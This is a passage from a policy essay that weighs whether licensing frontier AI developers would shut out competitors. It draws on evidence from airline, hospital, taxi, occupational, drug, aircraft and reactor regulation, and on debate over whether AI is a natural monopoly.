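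Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average railway journey was long (so that trucks were less of a threat), and where the roads were good. All three predictions held. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer an innocent explanation for the railway result: thinly populated states would have both longer railway journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. That does not explain Stigler's best piece of evidence. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though a heavy truck does the same damage to a road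 in either case.

Stigler's test on occupational licensing was weaker. He compared the years in which states began to license barbers, dentists, embalmers and other workers, expecting large and urban occupations to organise sooner and get their laws earlier. All the statistically significant results fit his prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant. When he pooled the occupations, having a larger share of workers in big cities predicted early licensing, but the size of the occupation did not. ProMarket calls the analysis crude, and Stigler admitted that the data were crude. Carrigan and Coglianese add that the states where licensing an occupation was most useful may have been the first to license it.

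Events in the 1970s also counted against Stigler's theory. Congress passed environmental and safety laws that industry opposed, then deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of many of the firms it had been protecting. Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, has proposed a more modest version, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that industries often resist the creation of a regulator but usually play a prominent part in what it does once it exists. If Peltzman is right, who supplies an AI regulator's information and staff ten years later matters more than the fact that some AI companies asked for regulation.

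A much larger study supports both sides of the argument. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) records when states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. States were more likely to license work in which mistakes could seriously hurt a customer, and they licensed it earlier. Lobbying also mattered. In nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by over 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants were also more likely to become regulated. A legislature can evidently respond to both a real danger and a trade's wish for less competition in the same law.

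### Airlines and the test of market need

From 1938 an American airline could not open a route between states without a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". To get one, it had to show that it was fit to fly and that the public needed its flights. Airlines already operating in 1938 could claim certificates for their existing routes under a "grandfather" clause. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which issued the certificates for most of the period from 1938 to 1978, also controlled fares, mergers and the closing of routes (Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*).

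The board therefore had to decide how many airlines each route could support. It once combined 45 route applications from 25 airlines into a single proceeding (U.S. Supreme Court, *CAB v. State Airlines, Inc*, 1950). In another case, it found that the market between Chicago and Miami could "support three carriers on an economic basis" and that a third would serve the public interest. Eastern Air Lines fought the board over that case in a federal appeals court (Second Circuit, *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*, 1959). Officials had no reliable way to know whether the right number was three or five. In most trades, nobody has to work out the right number of firms in advance, and a firm that misjudges demand loses its own money.

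The board was much more willing to move existing airlines between routes than to admit new airlines. It licensed some small regional airlines in the 1940s, but Stigler pointed out in 1971 that it had not allowed a single new trunk line, meaning a major long-distance carrier, since its creation. A Senate inquiry in 1975 counted 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline since 1950, none of which the board had granted.

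Airlines that flew only within one state did not need the Civil Aeronautics Board's permission, so economists could compare their fares with those of airlines that did. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, and Southwest began flying within Texas in 1971. In the mid-1970s, a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost roughly half as much as a flight of similar length between East Coast cities.

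Defenders of the board reasonably replied that California had better weather, the route was very busy, and the in-state airlines did not have to serve small towns at a loss. The comparison also reflects the effects of two policies, because the board fixed fares as well as restricting entry. With fares fixed, the big airlines competed by flying more often with emptier planes, so much of the extra money passengers paid covered the cost of empty seats instead of becoming profit. Even so, better weather and busy routes probably do not explain the whole difference.

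The harm came mainly from the test of market need and the control of fares. Safety cannot explain the later refusals, because the board lost its responsibility for safety to a separate agency in 1958. After President Carter signed the law deregulating the airlines in October 1978 (Keller, 2018, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*), airlines still had to meet the safety rules.

### Hospitals and their rivals' objections

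Many American states apply a similar test to hospitals. Under a certificate-of-need law, a provider must show that the community needs a new hospital, surgery centre or scanner before opening or buying one. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and in the 1970s Congress pressed other states to follow. At the time, insurers and government programmes generally paid hospitals according to their costs, which encouraged hospitals to buy too much equipment and find patients to use it on. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, began paying a fixed amount per diagnosis in 1983, and Congress stopped supporting the laws in 1986. Thirty-five states still had one in some form in January 2024, according to *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026).

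Their review had funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members the law protects. Mitchell and Slivinski, who wrote *After CON*, have often urged legislators to repeal these laws. The two pairs still agree on much about how the laws work.

Regulators usually estimate need from population forecasts and how heavily patients use existing facilities. If those facilities are not busy enough, the regulator rejects the newcomer. Mitchell and Slivinski point out that a hospital could in theory exploit this rule by buying expensive equipment and leaving it idle, the waste that the laws were supposed to prevent. Some regulators also refuse to approve a birth centre unless a hospital agrees in writing to take its emergency patients. The hospital can block the centre by declining to sign, although federal law requires it to treat emergencies anyway.

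In all but six of the states with certificate-of-need laws, competitors can formally object to an application. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. Mitchell and Slivinski report that some hospitals withdraw their objections once the applicant promises to stay out of their territory. Antitrust law would ordinarily forbid such a bargain. According to The Daily Economy's *Certificate-of-Need Laws Still Fail Patients*, in many states a board makes the final decision, and its members may work for existing providers.

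Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study of 262 applications made in Kentucky between 2019 and 2023, which suggests how much an objection might matter. Among applications that needed a full review, the state denied 16 per cent of the unopposed ones and 57 per cent of the opposed ones. Decisions took an average of 5.4 months without opposition and 10.2 months with it. Hospitals presumably choose which applications to oppose, so some of the opposed ones may have been weak or complicated to begin with, and the differences can't be attributed to the objections alone.

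Denials can also understate the effect of objections. In West Virginia the state denied only 4 per cent of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17 per cent because competitors opposed them. None of these figures include the people who never applied. Preparing an application with a consultant could cost a North Carolina hospital at least $27,000 in 2011, and an appeal could cost up to $300,000.

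#### Supply, price and quality

The evidence that these laws reduce supply is fairly strong. Six states stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centres between 1991 and 2019. A 2024 study by Thomas Stratmann and colleagues, which Courtemanche and Garuccio single out as particularly rigorous, compared changes in the number of centres in those states with changes elsewhere. It found that repeal raised the number of centres per person by over 40 per cent, and by over 90 per cent in rural areas. Another study compared counties on either side of state borders where only one state required a certificate for MRI scanners. The counties without the requirement had 6.4 more scanners per million people.

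Some of the lost supply may have been waste. Hellinger (2009), in *The Effect of Certificate-of-Need Laws on Hospital Beds and Healthcare Expenditures*, compared states at four dates between 1985 and 2000 and concluded that the laws cut hospital beds by about 10 per cent and health spending by almost 2 per cent. But a later study found that spending fell by 3 per cent in four states after they repealed their laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio judge the evidence on total spending mixed. They find only a few studies of prices, which disagree and cannot establish cause. Even a hospital with no local rival cannot charge whatever it likes, because it has to bargain with insurers over some prices and accept the government's figure for others.

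Findings on how certificate-of-need laws affect the quality of care vary by treatment. Several studies found that fewer patients died after heart bypass surgery once a state had repealed its law. After Pennsylvania's repeal in 1996, bypass operations shifted towards surgeons whose patients were less likely to die. For operations that surgery centres also perform, such as knee and back surgery, most estimates link the laws to better outcomes, possibly because reviewers check whether a new centre can get a patient to hospital quickly if something goes wrong. A state could keep that check without asking whether the town needs another surgery centre.

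The hospitals' finances fit Stigler's theory less well than one would expect. Most of the few studies find that the laws lower hospital profits or leave them unchanged, perhaps because a hospital needs a certificate for its own expansion too. Hospital associations nevertheless lobby hard to keep the laws. They may care most about keeping out surgery centres, which tend to take the most profitable patients. They also warn that repeal would close struggling hospitals. Stratmann and colleagues found no sign of this in rural areas, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a doubling of closures.

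### What the price of a taxi medallion measured

A New York taxi medallion is a permit to operate one yellow cab. The city fixes the number of medallions, which was 13,587 in 2019, and owners can sell them. The price rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, according to Rosenthal's *New York Times* investigation. By November 2019 the average price had fallen to $164,518, according to the New York City Council.

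A medallion does not make a driver more careful or a car more reliable, and the city has separate rules for both. A buyer pays for it because the cap keeps other cabs off the street. Suppose that owning a medallion brings in R dollars a year more than the same car and driver could earn in an open market. If the interest rate is r and the owner expects that advantage to last for ever, the medallion is worth

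P = R/r.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a price of $1 million corresponds to $50,000 a year in rent. Now suppose that in any year there is also a chance h that the cap will stop protecting its owners. The price becomes

P = R/(r + h).

If h is 10 per cent, the same $50,000 a year is worth $333,000. The price could therefore fall by two-thirds on the first convincing news of a competitor, before any owner lost a passenger. Uber and similar companies began competing with the yellow cabs in the early 2010s without buying medallions. Passengers then left, and a cab's average daily fares fell by 52 per cent between September 2013 and September 2019. Since the owner still had to pay for the car, the fuel and the driver, the rent would have fallen by more than half.

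But the peak price overstates the rent. Rosenthal found that lenders had offered reckless loans and that some industry leaders deliberately overpaid to push prices up, so part of the $1 million was a bubble like the one in American housing. Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have* cites the city's taxi commission, which said higher official fares also contributed to the rise. Anyone who bought a medallion after a fare increase would have paid for the higher fares through the purchase price.

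Most of the rent therefore went to whoever held a medallion while its price was rising. A driver who borrowed $1 million to buy one in 2014 had paid the expected rent to the seller and needed the cap on medallions just to repay the loan. The London soapmakers were in a similar position after buying their way back into their trade in 1637. Such owners have good reason to oppose new permits even though they are not getting rich. *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs 2022) describes hard-working owner-drivers left with enormous debts after medallion prices crashed. The cap caused the original damage, because without it there would have been no million-dollar permit to borrow against, but the lenders made the damage much worse.

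### Occupational licences

About one in five American workers needs a licence to work, including doctors, barbers and truck drivers. The law usually sets no maximum number of barbers and does not require an applicant to show that a town needs another one. Anyone who completes the training and passes the examination can start work. The proposals for AI safety approval therefore resemble occupational licensing more than they resemble the rules that airlines and taxi owners faced.

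Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, while neighbouring Wisconsin does not. Comparing dental assistants' wages in the two states could mislead, because workers in general might earn more in Minnesota. So Kleiner and Soltas used survey data from many states and occupations to ask whether dental assistants in Minnesota did unusually well, given how workers generally do in that state and how dental assistants do elsewhere.

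"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts employment by 29 per cent. Higher wages alone do not show that workers gain, because newcomers must first spend time and money on training. The paper estimates that the higher pay covers only about 60 per cent of that cost. Customers pay more but also value the work more highly, which makes up for about 80 per cent of the price increase.

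To weigh these effects together, Kleiner and Soltas use a model to infer what a change is worth to people from how they respond to it. If licensing made an occupation more attractive overall, more people would enter it, so a fall in employment shows that workers are worse off. If customers thought the better quality was worth the higher price, they would spend more in total on the occupation's services, so a fall in spending shows that customers are worse off. The combined loss is about 12 per cent of the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation, and workers bear about 70 per cent of that loss. Existing workers often avoid it because many laws exempt them from the new training, which would explain why they so often support licensing.

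The method works only if the differences between states are more or less accidental. Carollo and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since a strong professional association can bring about a law in its state. If the same association also raised its members' wages in other ways, the estimate would overstate the effect of licensing. Kleiner and Soltas also leave out two of the best reasons for licensing: harm to third parties, such as a passer-by hit by falling scaffolding, and mistakes by customers who do not realise how badly they need a trained electrician.

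They say their main result does not apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Extending the pattern in their data to such occupations implies that a licence raises what customers will pay by half, enough to make licensing worthwhile.

#### When licences improve the work

The clearest evidence that licensing can bring benefits comes from childbirth. States and cities introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, so researchers could compare places before and after. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2005) examined eleven occupations from roughly the same era and concluded that licensing had more to do with customers' inability to judge quality than with capture by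 the trades.

Benefits are harder to find in recent decades. *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* finds little evidence that licences improve quality, health or safety in developed countries. A table of research compiled by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, includes the midwife research but also a study of a rule requiring American accountants to complete 150 hours of university credit (*Appendix C*). The rule had no measurable effect on how fast accountants were promoted or how long they stayed with a firm. A first licence may drive out the most dangerous practitioners, but an extra year of study mainly delays people who would have been competent anyway.

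#### Control by practitioners

Practitioners often help decide what training a licence requires, which can restrict numbers even where the law sets no cap. Practising dentists made up most of North Carolina's dental board when it ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth. Medicine is a larger and less clear-cut case. The American Medical Association helps accredit medical schools, and new doctors need a medical degree to get a licence. Between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50 per cent, but first-year places at schools awarding the traditional MD degree grew by only 34 per cent, according to economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026). In 2025 these schools had 2.3 applicants for every place.

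The figure for places leaves out osteopathic schools, which also train doctors, and doctors who qualified abroad. But the United States has only 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Teaching hospitals and government funding also limit training, so the profession is not solely responsible for the shortage. Still, the case shows that a licence legally open to anyone qualified may be of little use to someone who cannot get the qualification.

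### Entry control and licensing in general

The airline, hospital and taxi laws all let the state turn away applicants whom nobody had found unsafe. The harm these laws did is good evidence against putting a cap or a test of market need in an AI law, but much weaker evidence against safety tests.

Letting rivals object to an application is a more general danger, because lawmakers could attach that right to any kind of licence. A hospital objecting to a new competitor has to argue that its town needs no more beds, which sounds self-interested. A large AI company could instead argue that a competitor's model was dangerous, and it might be right. A regulator would have to take the objection seriously without letting it double the waiting time, as objections seem to have done in Kentucky.

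Occupational licensing is the best of these cases for judging licences without caps, and it gives reason to doubt that leaving out a cap is enough. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduced employment by 29 per cent, mainly because the requirements took time and money to meet. That figure would not carry over to AI, because a state that loses some of its electricians still has thousands competing for work, whereas the loss of one or two frontier developers could change the whole market. The main argument for licensing AI is also the danger to people who never chose to use it, and Kleiner and Soltas assume there is no harm of that kind. Their 12 per cent loss could therefore greatly overstate the loss from a licence that prevented a catastrophe, or understate the loss from one that only kept out competitors.

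Licensing laws are also hard to undo. Carollo and colleagues found that states seldom repealed them, and eventually replaced more than half of their lighter rules, such as registration and voluntary certification, with compulsory licences. Some of those changes may have been sensible responses to problems the lighter rules had failed to solve. But a legislature that chooses registration for AI developers because it seems harmless should consider that a later one may replace it with compulsory licensing.

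## Do safety approvals protect established firms?

American law requires government approval for new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, but it does not limit how many companies may make them. People who want to license AI often use these systems as models, as Amodei does with aircraft. Yet large, long-established companies dominate all three industries. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large airliners. The approval requirements may have kept competitors out, or the products may cost so much to develop that few companies would try even without them.

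### What it takes to get a drug approved

A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it in the United States. Since 1962, it has also had to show that the drug works. According to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*, the company tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, then on people, and FDA staff review all the results. The human trials normally have three phases, each with more patients than the last. The averages below come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024).

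| Stage | Length in months | Patients per trial | Chance of reaching the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | – | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | – | 88.3% (approval) |

Multiplying the five chances gives 8.5 per cent, so about one candidate in twelve reaches the market. Because the phases overlap, the process takes just under ten years.

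Developing a successful drug costs $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including the cost of failures. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime brings the total to $879.3 million. The FDA's review accounts for only $2.6 million of the $172.7 million. According to *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the agency now charges $4.6 million for an application with clinical data, which is still small compared with the cost of the trials. But a responsible company would run some of those trials even if no law required them, so not all of the $879.3 million is a cost of regulation.

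Large drug companies seem to produce the evidence more cheaply. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each extra month one patient spends in a trial added about $6,200 to research spending at the 20 companies that spent most on research, and $8,500 at the rest. Those 20 companies ran 81 per cent of all trial activity in 2019. Some of the difference may reflect the kinds of trial each group runs, but a small company probably pays more to meet the same standard.

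### Protection without capture

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with Moss, argues that even an honest agency would favour large, established companies. In the model he set out in *Protection without Capture* (2004), all companies have the same political influence. The agency watches the trials and keeps revising its estimate of how dangerous a product is. If it approves a harmful one, its reputation suffers, and a recall does not repair the damage. If it waits, it learns more but annoys the patients who want the drug. Its best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls to

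δA − W.

Here A is what the agency gains from approving, δ is the rate at which it discounts the future, and W is the value of waiting for more evidence. W is larger when the agency knows less, so a product from an unfamiliar source has to look safer before the agency will stop the review.

In Carpenter's model, part of a product's danger depends on how careful its maker is, which the agency learns from the maker's earlier applications. Carpenter sets the agency's uncertainty about a new company (the variance of its estimate) at 1. Once the agency has approved M of the company's products, and if no others are pending, the uncertainty falls to 1/(1 + M). The agency is therefore a tenth as uncertain about a company with nine approved drugs as it is about a newcomer. If both submit equally good drugs with identical trial results, the newcomer can expect to wait longer. A familiar company with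 a slightly worse than average safety record can even get approved sooner than an unknown one if the review is short.

The first drug for a disease also has an advantage. Patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment, so a later drug may take longer to be approved even if it is better. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) found this pattern among 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. A drug one standard deviation later in the order of entry (measured on a logarithmic scale) waited 3.6 months longer. For medical devices, however, Ariel Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34 per cent longer in approval than the second, and that small companies were less likely to go first, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

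Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested the theory on 766 drugs submitted since 1979. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of applications from the companies with the highest sales but only 15 per cent of those from small ones. The number of earlier applications explained 30 to 55 per cent of the large companies' advantage. Adding the benefit of early entry raised the share explained to as much as 70 per cent. Using measures such as lobbying budgets, the researchers found no consistent evidence of political influence. Foreign companies got approvals about two months sooner than American ones, which is hard to explain if domestic firms had captured the agency.

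This study is good evidence against assuming regulatory capture whenever big companies do well. It is weaker evidence on whether the FDA learned to trust experienced companies or the companies learned what reviewers want. After thirty applications, a company may just write better ones. If so, clear public guidance would help newcomers a good deal, but it would help much less if the FDA were waiting to find out whether it could trust them. The study also leaves out drugs that companies abandoned before applying, which Carpenter and his colleagues think probably makes them understate the advantage of size.

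A regulator's errors, as well as its delays, can favour some companies over others. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting modelled a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. In their model, mistaken approvals tend to go to large companies and mistaken refusals to small ones when testing is short, and the pattern reverses when testing is long. A shorter test therefore doesn't necessarily favour newcomers, even though it costs them less.

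Carpenter doubts that the FDA's methods would transfer easily to AI. Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) point out that the product is hard to define, because other companies may adapt an AI model after its release, whereas a drug is a fixed molecule. Several businesses may contribute to the same harm, risks may spread from one system to another, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. Carpenter and Ezell object to applying drug approval "simplistically" and expect better testing to solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* is more favourable and calls for governments to consider approval rules seriously, but it too recommends several preparatory steps before applying them to frontier models.

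### The generic-drug bribes

Sometimes the favouritism was corrupt. In 1984 Congress made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have run out. Companies then competed to get their copies approved first, and some bribed FDA staff. Lachman Consultants' *Happy 40th Birthday Hatch-Waxman* (2024) reports that officials moved those companies' applications up the queue and gave competitors' applications to slow or unusually meticulous reviewers.

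Other companies complained, but the FDA would not act without proof. One of them eventually hired a private investigator, who found proof in a branch chief's rubbish. By July 1989 prosecutors had charged three FDA employees and three company executives (The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs*, 1989). The chairman of the House committee investigating the affair said that companies had paid, or offered to pay, seven of the 30 chemists and information officers in the generic drugs division (Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*). Charles Chang, a supervisory chemist, got a year of work release and a $10,000 fine, according to Pink Sheet. The *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992* let the government ban offenders from the approval process.

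The law didn't limit the number of generic drugs, but officials could still sell faster approval, because the first generic on the market usually earns the most. Approval times alone might never have exposed these officials, because in Carpenter's model even an honest agency makes some companies wait longer than others. A slow review therefore proves little without other evidence, such as what investigators found in an official's trash.

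### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification had the opposite problem, because it was too weak. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

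Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Democratic staff on the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they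 felt undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Deceiving a regulator is not the same as capturing it, and the pilots might have fooled even a regulator that delegated no work. But House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on another model. Congress, with the industry's support, had pushed the FAA to delegate more work in a law that took effect less than a month before the first crash. Together these events come much closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to steer regulation repeatedly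 and intentionally.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new company employee who will act on its behalf, and must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work that depends on them. Manufacturers must disclose details of critical systems, and supervisors who interfere with the FAA's representatives face penalties. These changes address what went wrong on the MAX, but they could not guarantee good oversight in the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and accident investigators criticised both Boeing and the FAA.

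Certification also favours established manufacturers in a way largely unrelated to delegation. The FAA approved the MAX as a change to the original 737, which it had certified in 1967, so Boeing could keep some features that did not meet current standards for new designs. A new manufacturer has no old certificate, so its whole design would have to meet those standards. The 2020 act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need modern cockpit alerts, but Congress lifted it in exchange for other safety improvements when two versions of the MAX were about to miss it.

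### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors, and until 2005 it also had to review new ones for antitrust problems. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, applied at the end of 2016 for approval of its first design. The commission's staff finished the technical review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. A start-up would have to raise that much money years before it could sell anything.

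Being familiar to the regulator seems to help here too. In May 2025, the commission approved NuScale's second design, a more powerful version of the first, after a review of less than two years. In January 2022, it refused an application from Oklo, a start-up with a very different kind of reactor, saying that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Oklo was free to apply again. The commission may have been unprepared for an unusual design, Oklo may have been unprepared for the review, or both.

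Reviews have since become faster. In December 2025 the commission's staff completed the safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, instead of the 27 they had first planned. The developer, TerraPower, is a newcomer, though Bill Gates founded it. Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, developers of advanced reactors pay $148 per hour of review instead of $318. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. The deadline and lower fee help newcomers without necessarily changing what they have to prove, while looser radiation limits would change the standard for both newcomers and incumbents.

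### How much harm do approvals prevent?

The best-known success of drug approval was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had repeatedly asked the company for more evidence. Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, fairly points out that the agency had not rejected the drug when the harm came to light, and might well have approved it eventually. But the drug could not be sold while the FDA was undecided. If officials had needed proof of danger to block it, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale.

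In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7% of drugs approved after that law later received the agency's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Newer drugs may have been riskier for other reasons. However, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) also found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Careful review probably prevents some harm, but it also does harm when patients die waiting for a good drug, and counts of recalls and warnings don't include those deaths.

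No crash of a large American passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification must deserve some of the credit, along with pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of earlier accidents. The value of reactor licensing is harder to measure because severe accidents are rare. Licensing could even cause more deaths if it led utilities to burn more coal, whose smoke kills people every year. The value of licensing frontier AI developers would also be hard to measure, since a regulator might prevent a catastrophe without anyone being able to tell.

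### Approval or the cost of development?

A case in which the rules changed but the technology did not is more useful than a count of the firms in an industry, because the count cannot show why there are so few.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used trends in the British drug industry to estimate how American companies would have fared without the FDA's rules. Small American firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost a little productivity but gained more in sales, because they had fewer competitors. British companies that wanted American customers may also have had to satisfy the FDA, which would tend to make the rules' effect look smaller than it was.

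Better evidence comes from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a lower class, comparing them with similar devices that stayed in their class. According to an industry survey he cites, approval costs a company $75 million on average in the highest class and $24 million in the middle one. After a move from the highest class to the middle, the number of companies entering the device business for the first time rose by 600 per cent. Existing device companies also entered these markets, but the largest increases in innovation came from smaller and less experienced firms. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly.

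When the FDA moved devices from the middle risk class to the lowest, first-time entry rose by 72 per cent, the prices of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32 per cent, and serious incidents declined. Rogers attributes part of the decline in incidents to lawsuits. Manufacturers in the lowest class could no longer cite FDA clearance to defend themselves in court, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, perhaps because a small firm can escape a ruinous judgment by going bankrupt.

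For these devices, then, the approval requirement itself kept companies out. But doctors already understood the dangers of these products, which included soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing. Rogers expects that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a technology fails could raise the risk. A new frontier model is closer to an untried device, so his results support easing approval as developers and regulators learn how the models fail, but give little support for starting without it.

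Development and construction costs would probably keep the number of aircraft and reactor makers small under almost any rules. The Canadian company Bombardier won certification for an all-new airliner, the C Series, in 2015. But the programme had run billions of dollars over budget and the aircraft sold slowly, and in 2018 Bombardier gave Airbus control of the programme for no cash. NuScale already had a certified reactor design when its first customers, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, cancelled their project in November 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen by more than half. Some of the cost of building an aircraft or a reactor comes from meeting safety rules, so even these cases do not completely separate the effect of the rules from the effect of other costs.

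A compute threshold would allow a more direct test for AI. If approval is the main burden, there should be many models just below the threshold and few just above it. If the main burden is the cost of chips and electricity, the number of models should fall smoothly as training compute increases, with no cluster just below the threshold.

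## How could an AI licence shut out competitors?

Very few companies train the most capable AI models, even where no licence is required. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. A licence requirement might keep others from joining them. It might also hold back the companies just behind, which limit what the leaders can charge by selling or giving away models that are almost as good.

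### Would AI become a monopoly anyway?

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Goldstein and Salib set out to answer, argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Nineteenth-century railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, since a second line between the same two towns was very expensive to build and mostly took passengers from the first. AI looks similar. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, but answering one more question costs it very little. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which may help it improve the model and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to consider regulating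 prices, funding competitors or building a public alternative before a monopolist is strong enough to resist.

If they are right, competition will fade with or without a licence. Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost deters newcomers only if it is large compared with the market. They compare a training cost of about $1 billion, plus perhaps $5 billion for running the models, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of over $13 billion. This leaves out research, which is also a fixed cost because a company has to keep paying for it to stay at the frontier. The leading companies were spending enough on research to make heavy losses. But the market has since grown a lot. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a report that by August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and that it had made an operating profit in its latest quarter.

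Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that competitors can imitate leading models quickly and cheaply. Developers such as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are consistently about as good as the world's best model was six months earlier. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had spent just over $5 million training its V3 model, which easily outperformed GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The $5 million excludes research, as does OpenAI's figure of $100 million for GPT-4.

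Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why a developer can catch up with a leading AI company cheaply. First, better techniques halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model can train it for far less. Better techniques alone would cut the cost by only about 40 per cent in six months, so their claim that a follower can catch up cheaply in that time depends mostly on the second reason.

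They also doubt that user data still matters much. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Engineers can design those problems without having any users. Two start-ups also overtook Google, even though it had invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 and had far more money and computers than its rivals.

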